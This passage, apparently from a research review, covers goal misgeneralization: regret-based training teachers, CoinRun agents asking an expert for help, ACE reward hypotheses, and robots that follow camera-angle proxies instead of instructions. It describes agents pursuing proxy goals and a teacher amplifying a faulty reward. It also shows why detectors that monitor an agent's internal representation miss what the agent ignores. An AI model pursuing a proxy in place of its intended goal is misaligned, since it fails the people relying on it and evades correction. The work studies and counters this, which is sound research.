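A regret-based teacher could be harmful if the reward is wrong. Suppose a programming error gives a reward of 3 for touching a certain wall, but only in one maze in 10,000, and the cheese gives a reward of 1. A mouse that goes for the cheese in that maze has a regret of 2 according to the faulty reward. Under randomisation this would reduce its average return by only 0.0002, probably too little to change its behaviour. A teacher could find the maze, repeat it and train the mouse to touch the wall, and a more effective teacher is more likely to do this.

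In the code checker's case, a regret-based teacher would select the mislabelled code and train the checker to predict the engineer's mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in unusual situations. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in the rare levels that distinguish it from other goals, but they did not test this.

### From gridworlds to larger systems

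The gridworld experiments give good evidence for the mechanism. With the same network and number of policy-training steps, repeating the right levels changed which goal the agents pursued. In Keys and Chests, comparing exact and sampled regret also shows that a poor estimate of regret can undo the benefit.

The maze experiments provide much less evidence about how well the method would work in a larger system. The mazes had only 13 by 13 squares, the researchers knew the proxy in advance, and a program could calculate the best possible return. For a household robot or a language model, there is usually no such program, and nobody can list every feature that might need to vary.

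Larger levels alone may make high-regret training less effective. When Mead and colleagues increased their training mazes from 13 by 13 to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 squares, level replay and ACCEL both did worse, even with the improved regret score. Their own generator did much better, but training took about four times as long. These results measure competence, but a teacher looking for rare levels that distinguish between goals would face the same search problem as one looking for rare mazes that require a key.

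In 2026, Brown and Young studied goals directly, but they varied the sequence of training goals instead of comparing teachers. Their tests with pairs of objects could show whether a regret-based teacher changes an agent's preferences or only corrects its behaviour in the levels the teacher finds.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because more capable systems should be better teachers, able to find or build situations that random draws would almost never produce. But the teacher would still need an accurate measure of what the agent could have achieved under the intended goal, and the experiments did not test whether greater capability would provide one.

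## What can be done when no training level separates the goals?

A teacher can repeat rare distinguishing levels, and editing levels can sometimes create them. But if no level available before deployment distinguishes the goals, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly has zero regret on every level, so reweighting the levels cannot correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that this case needs different assumptions. The missing information has to come from outside the training reward, and researchers have tried three sources: an expert who helps during deployment, a person who chooses between several readings of the reward, and a description of the goal in words.

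### Asking for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested the first option in CoinRun. The agent trained with the coin always at the far right, then played levels with the coin in a random place. At any step it could ask an expert to choose its next action. The expert was a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, that stood in for a human supervisor.

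The first trigger they tried was the agent's uncertainty about what to do:

1. Run the agent on ordinary training levels and record the probability of its likeliest action at every step.
2. Pick a percentile of these values, such as the 20th, as the threshold.
3. In the new levels, ask for help whenever the probability falls below the threshold.

They also tried four similar measures of uncertainty and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels. With each of the five measures, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it rarely asked for help. None of the measures was significantly better than the others.

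However, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. An agent that has learned to run right can be just as sure of its next step with a coin beside it as without one. Its uncertainty depends on whether it knows how to pursue its own goal, so it doesn't show whether that goal is the right one.

The thresholds point to the same problem. A threshold at the 20th percentile is set so that the agent requests help in 20% of steps on training levels. On the new levels, each threshold led to requests in almost the same percentage of steps as in training, so moving the coin had barely changed the agent's overall confidence.

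Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a network that learns to map familiar observations close to a central point, so that distance from that point indicates novelty. On raw images it did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal representation of the image, but its requests for help still did not coincide with the coin's appearance. Asking for help at random steps worked about as well as the anomaly detectors and clearly better than the uncertainty measures. Random requests probably came earlier in the level, when the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

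To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two asking policies directly on levels with moved coins. Both did far better than every other method. The policy that received the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. It mostly asked near ledges, where the expert's jumps often led to a coin.

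Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not encode the coin. The evidence is indirect, but the explanation is plausible because the agent could earn full reward in training without noticing the coin. A detector that monitors only this representation cannot flag an object the agent has learned to ignore.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar difficulties when comparing 23 methods in 19 environments. Each request for help reduced the agent's reward by $\alpha \bar{R}$, where $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, if the expert earns a reward of 10 over 100 steps and $\alpha$ is 0.5, each request subtracts 0.05.

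No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests for help were again surprisingly competitive. When policies for deciding when to ask for help were trained under the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those limited to the agent's internal features or action probabilities. But many of these tests changed things like the size of a maze or the difficulty of a game, so they are better evidence about lost competence than about wrong goals.

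If the agent can ask for help, the designer doesn't have to guess the proxy in advance. But somebody who knows the intended goal must be available throughout deployment, and the agent must ask before it does any damage. This would not work for the code checker described by Friedl and colleagues. Subtly faulty code looks like ordinary code, so the checker would not ask about it, and the engineer would give the wrong answer anyway. A designer who already suspects that the coin's position matters, and can change it in training, has a much simpler option. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of levels, which requires no expert during deployment.

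### Learning several readings of the reward

A learning system can also work out several goals that fit its training and let a person choose. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* did this with ACE, short for "algorithm for concept extrapolation":

1. Train on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and record which images come with a reward and which do not.
2. Explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, saving the images from the first 50 steps of each. The agent receives no reward information here.
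3. Use both sets of images to learn two candidate reward functions. One turned out to reward reaching the coin, and the other reaching the right-hand end.
4. Show a person an image that each function scores highly, and let the person pick the correct one.
5. Train the agent for 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, with the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions.

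| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: keep moving and jumping right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, function chosen by a person | 71.7% |

ACE changed the agent's behaviour as well as its score. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper has no comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is unclear how many misses were due to hazards rather than a poor reward function.

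The person supplied a single bit of information, a choice between two images. That was enough because the images made the difference obvious. Selection takes more work if a person has to label randomly drawn examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), an earlier method for classifiers, trains one network with several output heads. Each head has to fit the labelled training data, and a penalty pushes their predictions on unlabelled data to be as independent as possible. If there are $N$ heads and the best has an error rate $\Delta$ lower than the second best, then

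$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to pick the best head with probability at least $1-\delta$. With two heads and 95% confidence, that is 36 labels if their error rates differ by 50 percentage points, and 877 if they differ by 10. Two goals that rarely come apart are therefore expensive to tell apart with random examples, and it pays to look for the examples on which the heads disagree.

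*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach further for training data in which a misleading cue always predicts the correct label. The method learns several concepts that all fit the training data but disagree on new, unlabelled inputs.

These methods need unlabelled data in which the goals lead to different behaviour. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that their success depends heavily on how that data is distributed, and that using more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. The second finding is a concern when there are many possible proxies. In CoinRun, one of the two candidates happened to be correct, but if they had been "reach the end" and "reach the wall", the person could only have chosen between two wrong goals.

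The designer must be able to observe situations that expose the proxy and recognise the right goal when shown it, but does not need to know the proxy beforehand. In CoinRun, randomising the coin's position would again have been simpler. Learning several hypotheses makes more sense when a designer can collect observations but cannot attach a reliable reward to them, as with camera footage from the place where a robot will work.

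### Stating the goal in words

In the master's thesis *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, Starace (2023) proposes giving the policy a description of the task in ordinary language as an extra input. Starace regards a reward as a coarse way to communicate a task. If the cheese is always in a corner during training, a reward for finding it fits both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner, while the instruction "go to the cheese" fits only the first. The hope is that a more detailed description makes the policy less likely to learn the wrong goal.

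The agent still has to connect the words to the right things. If every training level comes with the instruction "go to the cheese", the agent can ignore it, because it never changes. Varying the instruction doesn't help either if the scene always gives it away. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a bound for robots that learn from demonstrations. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then

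$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the correct action once the robot has seen the image. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If a scene is equally likely to come with either of two instructions, the right side is one bit. It falls to 0.29 bits if one of the two comes up 95% of the time, and to zero if the scene has only one instruction.

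*APT* (2026) shows that if the right side is at most $\varepsilon$, the best policy that ignores instructions has a training loss within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that uses them. This resembles the first theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. Rare scenes that allow several instructions correspond to the distinguishing levels in that theorem.

Lian and colleagues tested the idea by training a robot model without instructions. They compared its success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with those of a model that received instructions.

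| Test set | Tasks per scene in training | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | One | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | One | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | Several | 9.8% | 97.4% |

High scores on the first three sets are therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions, but they don't prove that it ignores them. To find out whether it follows them, a researcher has to test it on scenes that conflict with the instruction.

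In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on pairs of tasks. Each task always had its own camera angle, so following the instruction and following the angle led to the same movements. In the crossed test, the robot received one task's instruction with the other task's camera angle. They also tried a remedy called task scrubbing, in which an extra network is trained to predict the task from the model's visual features while those features are continually altered to make the prediction fail. This makes the visual cue unreliable, so the policy learns to rely more on the words.

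| Model | Training | Success in crossed test | Attempts the wrong task in crossed test | Success in ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Standard | 10% | 0% | 62% |
| SmolVLA | Scrubbed | 73% | 0% | 74% |
| π0 | Standard | 0% | 99% | 70% |
| π0 | Scrubbed | 48% | 0% | 69% |
| π0.5 | Standard | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| π0.5 | Scrubbed | 28% | 28% | 45% |

With standard training, π0 did what the camera angle suggested almost every time, despite a clear instruction to do something else. SmolVLA trained on the same demonstrations but never did this, so the behaviour depends on the model as well as the data. Scrubbing was less reliable for π0.5, which still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time after one of three training runs.

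The remedy also worked on a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. When both the cup's colour and the background had matched the instruction in training, one model's success in 40 crossed trials rose from 0% to 100%. However, Gerigk and colleagues set the strength of the scrubbing for each model partly by its success in crossed cases. A designer without such cases could not do this, and the paper leaves open how else to set the strength. The experiments also covered only two tasks at a time.

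Even a robot that responds to its instruction may be pursuing a proxy. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested robot models by asking for a different object in an otherwise unchanged scene. Three of them went to the location from the scene's original task. Others responded to the new instruction, but moved the arm to where the requested object had been in training instead of where it was now. These models had learned to treat "fetch the bowl" as "go to where the bowl usually stands".

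Developers can also explain the task in words to whatever judges the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) explained the maze game to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that could solve only 10% of such mazes. They showed it recordings of a partly trained mouse and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, it identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. It then compared 1,800 pairs of runs in mazes with the cheese placed at random, and the researchers trained a reward model on its preferences. The mouse finished its training in the original mazes with rewards from this model.

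The mouse did better in new mazes for seven sizes of the region that held the cheese in training, and the improvement was clearest at size 4. It did not improve at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. The judge's reward was based on the intended goal, but the mouse trained only in mazes where the same path achieved both goals. The limit on reweighting levels applies here too, because a better reward cannot correct a policy in levels where it already behaves correctly.

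A person can instead tell the learner in words which features to ignore. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to turn an instruction into a mask over the features of a situation, and the mask guides a system that infers rewards from demonstrations. Clarifying ambiguous instructions beforehand made the masks more accurate and gave the best results on preferences that the system had not trained on. The method requires somebody to list the features and know which are irrelevant, and a designer who knew that and controlled the simulator could randomise the irrelevant features instead.

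Language helps mainly because a model may already have learned what the words refer to. In the experiments by Gerigk and colleagues, models that had already trained on a wide range of robot tasks gave instructions more weight from the start. Where this earlier learning is too weak, the most direct remedy is to pair the same scene with different instructions, as the Goal tasks in LIBERO do. This is also a form of randomisation, since it varies which instruction goes with which scene, and it requires training levels that separate the goals.
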